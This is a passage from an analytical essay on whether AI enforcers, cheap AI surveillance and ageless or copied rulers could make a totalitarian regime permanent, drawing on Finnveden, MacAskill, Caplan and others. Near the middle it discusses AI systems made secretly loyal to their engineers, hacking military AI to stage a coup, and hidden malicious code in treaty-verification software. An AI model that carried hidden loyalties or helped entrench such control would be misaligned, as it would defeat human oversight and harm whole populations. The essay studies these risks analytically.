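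The remedies for drift would make moral discovery even less likely. Finnveden and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs such as patterns of thought that show doubt about the institution's original principles, and a regime could modify any system that had them. They acknowledge that the same methods suppress both accidental changes and changes of mind that many people would welcome. But if careful thought leads all minds to the same values, a fresh copy that heard the full argument would adopt those values too. The regime could then keep its goals only by keeping the argument from the copies that make the final decisions.

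## Could AI enforcers replace the people a ruler depends on?

Even an AGI that never changed its reading of the constitution would need someone to enforce its rulings. Rulers have always relied on other people for this. Soldiers and police apply force, officials collect taxes and pass on orders, and workers produce food, fuel and weapons. Any of these people can refuse, and the armed ones can seize power.

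Soldiers ended the Russian monarchy in March 1917 by refusing orders. After days of strikes and bread protests in Petrograd, the capital, Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to put them down. On 11 March troops fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. The next morning men of the Volynsky Regiment, who had done some of the shooting, refused to go out again, killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to win over other units. By evening more than 60,000 soldiers had joined the revolt. No force left in the capital would obey Nicholas. His senior generals advised him to abdicate, and he did so on 15 March.

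Officials and workers can bring down a government by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. Most ministry staff ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay out money, and a general strike cut off the city's power, water and trams. Kapp gave up after four days, although no army had attacked him.

Refusing a ruler's orders works when refusal spreads faster than the ruler can replace the people who refuse, so a single refusal is rarely enough. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese leadership jailed him and found other commanders.

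### What automation would change

A ruler could use AI enforcers to replace all the people he or she depends on. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs 1.5 million. Whoever leads such a large undertaking has to convince the staff that it is good, or at least acceptable. Leaders wouldn't have to convince an AI workforce, so a small group might take over even a powerful democracy without help from anyone else. Hadshar adds that governments now benefit from having healthy, contented citizens, who pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If most government revenue came from AI companies, governments would lose this self-interested reason to look after people.

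Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that insiders join or allow from rebellions that succeed against a loyal state. The revolt in Petrograd succeeded because the army joined it. If loyal AI systems did every critical job, no insider could launch a revolt or stand aside while others did. Rebels would have to defeat the regime's forces, which is implausible if the regime is far stronger than its population. Even rebels who win on the battlefield have usually had help from the other side. In 1991 Ethiopian rebels beat one of the largest armies in Africa after years of war, but by the end many of its soldiers were surrendering or deserting. AI enforcers that never surrendered or deserted would deprive rebels of this help too.

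A strike like the one against Kapp would also fail. Finnveden and colleagues argue that once AI systems ran the regime's army and produced its energy and goods, nobody could harm it by doing nothing. Opponents would have to act against it, which is easier to notice than staying at home. They also don't see governing the whole world as a barrier, since China already administers nearly a fifth of the world's people, and copying would let one official work in many places at once. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

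Insiders sometimes attempt a coup to stop a leader from changing course, as Soviet hardliners did against Gorbachev in August 1991. AI enforcers loyal to whoever held office would protect a ruler who abandoned the regime's founding goals, while enforcers loyal to a constitution would remove that ruler and keep the goals in force.

### The price of watching everyone

Loyal enforcers have to find out about a plot before they can stop it. The surest method would be to assign an AI watcher to every person around the clock. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues estimated what such a watcher would cost from the price of renting eight A100s, a chip made by Nvidia. Together the eight chips do between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, probably at least as many as a human brain, and they cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost

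8 billion × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion a year,

or about seven times world output at the time. A hundredfold fall in price would bring the bill down to $7 trillion.

The price has fallen since 2022, but by much less than a hundredfold. A single B200, a newer Nvidia chip, does roughly as much arithmetic as eight A100s, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts the B200's 2026 rental price at $3.68 an hour in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The yearly bill would now be about $260 trillion, a little over twice world output. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, the hundredfold fall from the 2022 price would come around 2039. Prices can also rise for a while. One-year contracts for the H100, the generation between the A100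 and the B200, went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

A regime would also need the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. The table compares that total with what three levels of surveillance would require.

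| Level of surveillance | Watchers running at once | Yearly cost at the 2026 price | Share of the 2025 chip stock required |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher per person | 8 billion | $260 trillion | 900 times the stock |
| One per 60 people | 133 million | $4.3 trillion | 15 times the stock |
| One per 1,000 people | 8 million | $260 billion | 90% of the stock |

The middle row matches the Stasi, the East German secret police, which had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers for some 16 million people in 1989. Applying that ratio worldwide would cost more than all countries now spend on their armed forces, but a rich global regime could afford it.

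According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued, the world would have enough chips to match the Stasi's ratio of watchers to people around the end of 2028, and to have one watcher per person in 2033. The later date is doubtful because computing power per dollar is improving much more slowly than the total sold is growing, so spending would have to almost double every year, from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to about $90 trillion in 2033. At around 1,000 watts per chip, 8 billion watchers would also use 8 terawatts of electricity, more than twice what the world generates.

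These figures may overstate the cost, because a watcher doesn't need a brain's worth of computing to notice that someone is buying explosives. A small model could read everyone's messages and call in a full-scale watcher only when something looked suspicious. If the full-scale watchers spent an average of 14 minutes a day on each person, they would cost $2.6 trillion a year at the 2026 price. Better software and chip designs also lower the cost. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

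Finnveden and colleagues argue that anyone trying to overthrow the regime would probably have to take many dangerous steps, and that the watchers could catch them at any one of these. If a plot takes 50 steps and the watchers have a chance q of noticing each one, the plot succeeds with probability

(1 − q)⁵⁰.

If the watchers have a 10% chance of noticing each of a plot's fifty steps, about 1 plot in 190 succeeds. If the chance is 25%, about 1 in 1.8 million does. If one such plot began every year, the regime would have an even chance of falling within about 135 years at the lower detection rate and a 57% chance of lasting a million years at the higher one. A fairly modest improvement in detection can therefore make a regime last far longer, provided that the chances of noticing each step are independent. They would not be independent if conspirators found a blind spot that they could use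 for all fifty steps.

Surveillance is also useless if nobody acts on it. The Stasi knew about the protests in Leipzig in October 1989, but when about 70,000 people marched on the 9th, local officials and commanders let them pass. To avoid depending on people like these, a ruler would need AI to do the policing as well as the surveillance.

### How much control is enough?

Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could manage with far less surveillance than this, though they call their estimate of the minimum more speculative than their argument that control is possible. The institution would still have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power of similar economic or military strength. It would also have to stop people from leaving for parts of space it did not yet govern, where they could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it.

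All of these projects need a lot of equipment, so a regime might detect them by watching factories, laboratories and launch sites, without listening to private conversations. Preventing worldwide destruction might still require extensive surveillance. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to deal with that threat, whether or not it wanted a permanent regime.

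The regime might not need to control what people thought or said. Human dictatorships have to worry about ideas because their soldiers and officials may come to believe them. If AI enforcers were reliably loyal, an underground newspaper could turn the whole population against the regime without weakening it. Finnveden and colleagues allow two exceptions. The regime might have to suppress any arguments that could make its AI systems' goals drift, and it might have to suppress particular technologies. For example, if it had chosen a less capable kind of AI for its enforcers because that kind had more stable goals, it would have to stop others from developing anything more capable. Watchers may also fail to understand what a much more capable AI system is doing, even if they can see its every action.

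Today, a regime that wanted to keep rivals from building a large AI force would only have to watch a few places. As Epoch AI explains, one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and three firms make most of the specialised memory. But controlling the supply of new chips does not guarantee control over where they go. Despite American export controls, smugglers had brought an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total. A world regime could do better, since it could inspect every data centre and no foreign government would be helping the smugglers. Still, a rebel group might need far fewer chips than China does.

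### Citizens designed to approve of the regime

A ruler could also reduce the need for surveillance by changing the population. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill predicts that most of the beings created after AGI will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose. He thinks it will probably become possible to choose the preferences of biological children too. He considers it much more likely that the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would sincerely approve of their leader, because someone had designed them to, than that they would secretly hate the regime, as people do in fictional dictatorships such as the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*. He thinks a ruler who was certain of their loyalty would not need to watch them.

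That certainty would be hard to achieve. If the design failed for one person in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 potential rebels. They would pose little danger to a regime with loyal enforcers, but they might threaten one that had got rid of its enforcers because it expected no resistance. A flaw in the design itself would be worse, because the whole population might turn against the regime at once. A new regime would also have to control the people already alive when it took power, whom nobody had designed. Designed loyalty could therefore make an established regime safer, but it would not help much in the early years.

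Finnveden and colleagues mention an even more extreme possibility, in which the regime replaces the whole population with loyal AI systems. They think stability requires far less than this.

### What the enforcers would depend on

A ruler who had only AI software would still depend on workers to mine copper, run power stations, make chips and robots, and repair whatever breaks. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do all of these tasks, so their argument applies only once machines can build and repair other machines without human help. A regime that automated its army first would still need human workers, such as electricians.

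Robot soldiers could force the electricians to work, as many rulers have done with human guards. The regime could also outlast a strike if it had two years' worth of fuel and spare parts and the strikers had food for only a few weeks. Sabotage would be harder to prevent, especially in chip factories, where the work requires rare expertise and other people may not be able to spot a deliberate fault. As automation advanced, the regime would depend on fewer people, but each could do it more harm, so a thousand irreplaceable engineers might have more leverage than a million soldiers once had.

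An automated army can also change sides faster than a human one. The mutineers in Petrograd took a day to go from barracks to barracks and win over the garrison. Hadshar warns that a company or country with a big lead in hacking might break into many military AI systems at once and either disable them or use them to stage a coup. The regime could reduce this danger by keeping its systems on separate networks, but that would make it harder to supervise and regularly reset them, as the proposed remedies for value drift require.

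The people who train the enforcers, update their software or give them orders would become the new insiders. Hadshar describes two ways they could take power. If designers made military AI systems loyal to a particular official instead of to the law, that official could use them for a coup. Engineers could also make the systems secretly loyal to the engineers themselves, and this loyalty might be very hard to detect and might spread to later generations of AI. Even in human armies, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because the plotters persuaded the other units not to intervene, which someone who secretly controlled an automated army would not have to do.

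A regime could reduce the risk of betrayal by dividing control of the enforcers' software among several custodians. Suppose that changing the software takes the agreement of three custodians out of five, and that each has a 1% chance of turning traitor in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three do so in the same year is about 1 in 100,000, which is still 14 times too high to give the regime even odds of surviving a million years. With seven custodians, four of whom must agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 3 million. But conspirators recruit each other, so the true risk would be higher. The regime could eventually give this authority to AI systems once it trusted them completely. Until then, any four of the seven custodians could also block every update by refusing to approve it, so the ruler would still depend on their cooperation.

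## How much stability would a regime gain if its ruler never had to be replaced?

The succession problem is the risk that a regime changes or collapses when its leader dies or steps down. Even a regime with perfectly obedient robots faces this risk, because the robots have to start obeying someone else when the ruler dies. Caplan thinks the succession problem did more than anything else to end totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China.

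### What changed after Stalin and Mao

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, even though their policies starved millions. The major changes came under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the Party. The colleagues who removed him in 1964 suppressed talk of the Party's past mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 the Party chose Gorbachev, who was 54. His reforms started out moderate but kept growing, and the Soviet Union broke up six years after he took office. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976,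 in effect privatised farming and moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer considers it totalitarian.

Caplan thinks these systems changed because their new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. He rejects the common Western assumption that the systems had stopped working, because communist rule was most secure when the economy was at its worst, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this for themselves, so doubt spread among the people from whom the next leader would come.

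A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by isolating the country, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. Caplan expects isolation to work for a few generations at most. Albania managed one succession this way. Enver Hoxha ruled for four decades until he died in 1985, and his successor, Ramiz Alia, kept the system in place until 1990, when protests led him to allow opposition parties.

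Caplan admits he has few cases to go on, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one. North Korea is a case against him, since the Kims have passed on power twice without much softening. He thinks the communist parties could have handled succession much better. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed instead of purging him. Future rulers might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep secret sceptics out of the party. But if each ruler reigned for 20 years, a regime would go through 50,000 successions in a million years. To have even odds of keeping its goals, it would have to choose the wrong person less than once in 72,000 attempts.

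### Three ways to do without a successor

The simplest idea is to keep the ruler alive. Caplan told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that Stalin had a research programme to make himself immortal, and put the chance that Stalin would still be in power if it had worked at 80%.

A ruler who never aged could still die in a plane crash or be shot. Ten-year-olds in rich countries, who are among the safest people alive, have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. An ageless ruler with the same risk would probably live another thousand years, but almost certainly not a million.

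The ruler might also have a change of heart, which matters more in a regime where nobody can object. Mao began the 1950s as an ally of the Soviet Union, but by 1969 his troops were fighting Soviet soldiers on the border. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that people may eventually be able to edit their own minds so precisely that a zealot could make a belief immune to any future evidence. A ruler could use this to prevent a change of heart, but would then also be unable to recover from a mistake.

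Living longer would not make a ruler better informed, either. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), a mathematical model of how advisers distort what an autocrat hears, suggests that the damage grows over a long reign. It recommends that dictators let competent advisers govern, allow them to retract statements without punishment, and listen to a wide range of opinions. It recommends that dictators who can't do this leave after about as long as a democratic leader would serve. Bad government does not necessarily bring a regime down, as Caplan's point about the famines shows, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that all realistic autocracies are inherently unstable. AI advisers with no careers to protect might also give a dictator more honest reports, as long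 as nobody had trained them to please him.

Copying the ruler would protect the regime from losing him in an accident. In MacAskill's hypothetical example, Stalin fills the Politburo with copies of himself, which he could make either by uploading his mind or by training an AGI to imitate him closely. An assassin would then have to destroy every copy and every backup. An imitation would probably be easier to make than an upload, but it could learn only from what Stalin had said and done, and he hid a great deal even from his closest colleagues.

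But the copies might fight each other, a danger that Finnveden and colleagues see in copying anyone with partly selfish goals. Each copy of Stalin, for example, would think of itself as Stalin and want to rule. In the early 1920s, Stalin shared the Politburo with Lenin and five other men. Lenin died of natural causes, one of the others killed himself as arrest approached, and Stalin had the remaining four killed. A Politburo of his copies seems unlikely to be stable.

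Engineers might be able to edit the copies to care more about the regime than about themselves. They could also run only one copy at a time and replace it every ten years with a fresh one from the original file. Each replacement would still be a succession of sorts, because the new Stalin would have to rely on the officials who briefed him.

The remaining option is to give final authority to an AI system instructed to pursue the ruler's goals. Such a system would not age, and its copies would have no reason to compete if they all had the same goals for the world and none for themselves. Its goals might still drift, and a regime could have trouble putting it in charge. Dictators have good reason to fear a strong heir. Mao turned on his first two chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and neither outlived him. A ruler could keep the AI switched off until his death, but it would then take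 over without ever having governed. He could instead put it in charge during his lifetime, but the regime's goals would still depend on his mind unless he gave up the right to change its instructions, which would make him subject to its authority.

### How often does death end a dictator's rule?

The main evidence that death matters little comes from Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford. He described it in a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg took the most authoritarian leaders from a database of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of losing power:

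risk at time t = baseline risk at time t × e^(β × age).

The baseline is the risk that depends only on how long the leader has been in power, and β measures the effect of age. Sandberg then used the model to simulate a world in which these leaders did not age. This added four years to their average of about twelve years in power. He explained that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and most lose power to ambitious people around them. Their risk of losing power is high at first, declines as they get rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of age.

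Sandberg does not seem to have published the full analysis, which Finnveden and colleagues still described as forthcoming in 2022, but other data allow a rough check. If the risk of losing power is the same every year, an average of 12 years in power means a yearly risk of 1/12, and an average of 16 means 1/16. The difference, 1/48 or about 2.1% a year, is the part due to ageing. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. Geddes and colleagues counted 4,587 years of autocratic rule in nearly the same period, which gives a death rate of about 1.7% a year. This is close to 2.1%, and some of the gap could come from frail rulers whom rivals removed before they died.

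Caplan objected in his interview that the average dictator is a poor guide to one who has a stranglehold on his country. He gave an ageless Stalin an 80% chance of surviving the 65 years between Stalin's actual death and the interview, because Stalin had mastered absolute power at home and had nuclear weapons to deter invaders. At the average risk without ageing, the chance would be less than 2%. But Stalin was turning on his closest colleagues in his last months, which gave them good reason to want him gone. It is impossible to tell from the data what would have happened, since every ruler in them aged. Even if one dictator in fifty was secure enough to rule for a thousand years, he would have died of old age long before anyone could see that he was.

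Even Caplan's figure is far too low to make a regime permanent. An 80% chance of surviving 65 years means a yearly risk of about 1 in 290, which is no better than that of the average empire in Ciliberti's sample. If that risk stayed constant, an ageless Stalin would have a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years and no realistic chance of ruling for a million.

### What happens to the regime when a dictator dies?

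Regimes usually survive the death of a dictator. In 87% of the 79 cases, the regime remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), an announcement from Michigan State University. After other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, only 43% of regimes lasted another year, according to ScienceBlog's version of the announcement. This comparison makes death look more harmless than it is, because dictators who die naturally tend to have already secured their regimes, while an invading army usually intends to end the regime.

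Some regimes do collapse when their leader dies. Sékou Touré had ruled Guinea for 26 years when he died after emergency heart surgery in 1984. Within days the army seized power, disbanded his party and abolished the constitution. The 87% figure implies that about ten of the 79 deaths were followed by a similar collapse. Geddes and colleagues recorded at most 280 regime breakdowns in roughly the same period, so a leader's natural death preceded only about 4% of them, or slightly more.

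A regime can count as intact in these figures even after its goals have changed. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years in power, his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over smoothly. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, writing for Good Authority that year, called the case typical. Uzbekistan remained an autocracy, but over the next two years Mirziyoyev freed political prisoners, let the currency float and dismissed the powerful head of the security service.

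The difference is even clearer in the Soviet Union. Five of its leaders died in office of natural causes: Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko. None of these deaths ended the regime within a year, but three of the successors, Stalin, Khrushchev and Gorbachev, went on to change the country's course radically. Caplan notes that within weeks of Stalin's death, policies changed in ways nobody could safely have suggested while he was alive.

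Sandberg and Caplan can both be right because they studied different questions. Sandberg measured how long rulers stay in office, and death ends only a minority of reigns. Caplan asked when totalitarian regimes changed their aims. Those changes mostly followed the death of a secure ruler, because secure rulers rarely leave office any other way. Caplan's question is more relevant here, since a regime lasts only as long as some power enforces its founding goals.

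The difference also changes the estimated risk. Rulers' natural deaths led to the end of a regime in about 0.22% of the years of autocratic rule, or 1 in 450. If half of all rulers' natural deaths led to a successor who abandoned the founding goals, the yearly risk would be nearly 0.9%. That half is a guess based on very few cases, and someone who counted only complete reversals would choose a lower figure. But even a risk of 1 in 450 is over 3,000 times too high for a 50% chance of lasting a million years, so a permanent regime would have to solve the succession problem.

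### Why ending succession matters more once other dangers are gone

Sandberg's four years are also a product of how dangerous a dictator's life has been. If the yearly risk from ageing is a and the risk from everything else is o, and both are constant, the average time in power is

1 / (a + o).

Ending ageing removes a, which makes little difference while o is large. The table keeps a at 1/48 and reduces the other risks.

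| Yearly risk from everything except ageing | Average time in power with ageing | Average time in power without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 (Sandberg's average dictator) | 12 years | 16 years |
| 1 in 100 | 32 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 48 years | 1.4 million years |

Real ageing is harsher than this, since the risk of death climbs steeply in old age and no ruler has lived much past 100, but the pattern would be the same. A longer life adds four years to the rule of a dictator surrounded by plotters. But if loyal AI enforcers made coups almost impossible, death would become the main limit on how long he could rule.

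Dictatorships may already be moving in this direction. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. The rise is better explained by dictators living longer and becoming harder to remove than by their taking power at an older age. If so, natural death probably accounts for a growing share of dictators' exits from power, and an average that includes the Cold War, when coups were common, understates how much a longer life would extend a secure dictator's rule now.

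Keeping the ruler alive is only one way to gain this stability, and not the best one over a million years. A regime that had given final authority to a reliable AI system would gain little from an immortal founder, and it might be safer without a founder who could still change the AI's orders.

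## Could the regime keep out rival powers?

A regime with loyal AI enforcers and a ruler who never needed replacing could still lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues largely avoid this problem by assuming that their dominant institution starts out with uncontested military and economic power. They add only that people could set up a world government, or something similarly extensive, if a large enough part of the world wanted one. No such institution has ever existed, but they consider this weak evidence about the future because the technology to run one is fairly recent.

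This does not explain how a tyranny would become dominant. It could use a lead in AI to overpower every other country, or it could take over a world government that others had founded by agreement.

### How a regime might come to dominate the world

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill predicts that once AI starts to rapidly improve AI, one country or alliance will become far more powerful than all the others, even if its initial lead is small. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a country's power grows ever faster, in inverse proportion to the time left before growth reaches its peak, and that a rival follows the same path one year behind. Then

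leader's power ÷ rival's power = 1 + 1/(years until the leader's peak).

A leader one year ahead of its rival is 10% more powerful ten years before the peak, twice as powerful one year before, and 13 times as powerful one month before. With ordinary growth of 3% a year, the same lead would never make it more than 3% more powerful.

The advantage would be brief, however. Growth must eventually slow, and the rival would reach the same level a year later, or sooner if it stole the technology. The leader would have to subdue its rivals before then. In the paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi adds that several countries might take off at nearly the same time, leaving none with an overwhelming lead.

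Assadi also considers a slower version. By his figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. Even that might not be enough for conquest, because a coalition with the remaining 5% could still deter an attack if it had nuclear weapons. A country that alone knew how to block nuclear missiles would not have this problem, and it might not need to fight. Clare suggests in 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* that threats might be enough to make rivals hand over control of critical systems.

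Countries could also form a world government voluntarily. Today's international bodies mostly rely on rewards and mild penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building bombs, but it has no army. Assadi thinks such a body would become a world government if it could impose its decisions by force. A new ideology could also unite countries unexpectedly. Someone in the year 600 guessing which state might come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would have thought of Persia and Byzantium, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

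Few countries would knowingly agree to be ruled by a tyrant, so voluntary union would probably lead to tyranny only if someone captured the new government later. Clare points out that totalitarians have taken over democratic countries in this way. A tyrant who captured a world government would control the whole world without having to conquer it.

### Caplan's warning about world government

Caplan fears that people will build such a government to protect themselves from some other threat. In a passage from his chapter that he quoted on Econlib, he describes a future in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government" and so prepare the way for totalitarianism. According to the earlier profile by 80,000 Hours, Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that persuaded people they faced a grave danger and could overcome it only through great sacrifices and total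 control. A new technology that let terrorists engineer a pandemic might persuade governments to form a union with sweeping surveillance powers.

Caplan argues that people underrate moderation and inaction. He observes that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged total war on it often stifled their economies and starved. But inaction is a good policy only if the danger is exaggerated. Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens preventive policing and global governance. If he is right, refusing to build strong institutions could be riskier than building them. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk of totalitarianism, but is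 unsure how to weigh the two.

Ćirković, who edited with Bostrom the book containing Caplan's chapter, suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could also backfire. He argues that totalitarian repression drives some victims to want to destroy civilisation, and that more policing, even if well intended, could radicalise more people. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is a conjecture. He would prefer to map future technologies so that governments could find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them.

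Caplan's warning is most convincing when applied to such an institution's powers, whatever its name. A body that prevented every catastrophe would need the power to inspect laboratories and data centres everywhere and close them by force. A dominant institution needs the same powers to stop rivals from arming, so whoever captured the body would already have much of what Finnveden and colleagues think permanent rule requires. An inspectorate that could only publish its findings would be far less useful to a tyrant, but also less able to stop a determined terrorist. World government would also remove a safeguard, because people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving abroad, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out.

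### Could a regime last without ruling the world?

Clare thinks the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future may be for a totalitarian group to take over one of today's great powers and entrench itself there. MacAskill thinks an AI-enforced constitution in a single country could last indefinitely if that country later came to dominate the world or could permanently keep its share of power.

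North Korea is poor, but it deters much richer enemies with nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul. Isolation can also protect a country, but it may end suddenly. Finnveden and colleagues cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

A permanent regime would need protection that never lapses. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders for a time, until attackers found ways to overcome them. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime must keep its chance of losing a war that would end it to about 1 in 1.4 million a year or less, even if nothing else threatens it. A balance of power between several armed countries would have to be far more peaceful than any in history.

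Rivals also limit how a regime can protect itself from change. A world regime could give up growth and new technology to keep its goals fixed, but that is much riskier for a country with neighbours. If a regime and its rival started out equally rich, and the regime grew by 2% a year and the rival by 3%, the rival would be about 130 times richer after 500 years. To survive, the regime would need a defence that worked almost regardless of the attacker's wealth.

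**Would other countries unite against it?** Clare thinks a would-be permanent dictator is unlikely to succeed, partly because other countries would have a strong reason to resist a stable totalitarian superpower, which would be bad for everyone else. NATO members spent nearly $1.2 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and he suggests that some of that money could count towards this resistance.

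The researcher David Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate. Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did so, and he sees a loose alliance today that includes Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Democracies might not intervene either, if they cared more about sovereignty or their own safety than about the regime's victims. Althaus therefore thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely to keep part of the world indefinitely than to rule all of it.

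The fall of the Khmer Rouge supports parts of both views. Vietnam, also a communist dictatorship, invaded Cambodia in December 1978 after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, and overthrew the regime within weeks. China then attacked Vietnam in retaliation, and the United Nations let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. Other countries did not unite against one of the most murderous governments of the century, but one neighbour, acting for its own reasons, brought it down. A regime without world dominance would have to deter every neighbour that had a reason to attack, whatever that neighbour's politics.

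**Could AI enforce a peace treaty?** If a regime couldn't defeat its rivals, it could try to bind them with a treaty. Assadi explains why countries now find this difficult. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed territory in that proportion, but the second country can't know that the first won't demand more once it grows stronger. Countries could reduce this problem by depositing large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement.

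Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival powers could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between their goals, then arm these systems to enforce it. In MacAskill's version, every military and police robot in both countries would have to be loyal to the treaty, and each side would have to be able to verify this by examining the other's systems. Both sides would then avoid the damage of a war. A tyranny could use such a treaty to make its borders permanent while its neighbours stayed free.

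Verification is the weak point of a treaty between rival powers. Assadi describes a 2015 competition in which programmers had to hide malicious code in software that looked harmless. The software was supposed to help two disarming countries check that the objects they dismantled were real nuclear warheads. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for destroying fakes while keeping its real warheads. An AI system trained on data may be even harder to check than a program that people wrote line by line. A treaty could also fail because inspectors never found a robot factory.

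**Would star systems be easier to defend?** MacAskill thinks settling space might lead to lasting defence dominance. If nobody could take a star system from its owners, whoever claimed it first could keep it indefinitely. The way people first divided the stars, whether by auction or first come, first served, would then largely determine who held power from then on. This could happen soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base.

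Distance may not favour the defender, though. A one-kilogram object moving at 99% of the speed of light has about as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. It would arrive only slightly later than the light from its launch, giving almost no warning. A regime with thousands of sites spread through a star system might survive such attacks, but nobody knows which side would have the advantage.

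### Would competition keep changing the winners?

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. One power might take over the world and impose its values, or competition might continue until the values best suited to it became the most common. Hanson doubts that AI makes a takeover likely. He argues that immortality does not give anyone control of the world, since immortal beings could compete with each other, as do bacteria, which biologists long thought were immortal. He thinks MacAskill's prediction depends on a "foom" scenario, in which one AI system quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. Hanson considers this improbable, based on arguments he has made elsewhere.

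The argument in MacAskill's later essay depends less on a single AI system, because a country with a modest lead could also become dominant. But Hanson's doubt about sudden change would still weaken the case for that route. If AI improved gradually everywhere, a tyrant would have to rely on the slower routes of agreement and capture.

Hanson's other objection resembles Caplan's warning. MacAskill wants humanity to have time to reflect before any values become permanent, and he proposes international rules to stop any single country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself make values permanent. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than among competing countries.

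Assadi gives the conditions for what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory. Nobody could have organised a worldwide decision to remain hunter-gatherers.

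Assadi thinks it is hard to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. This gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

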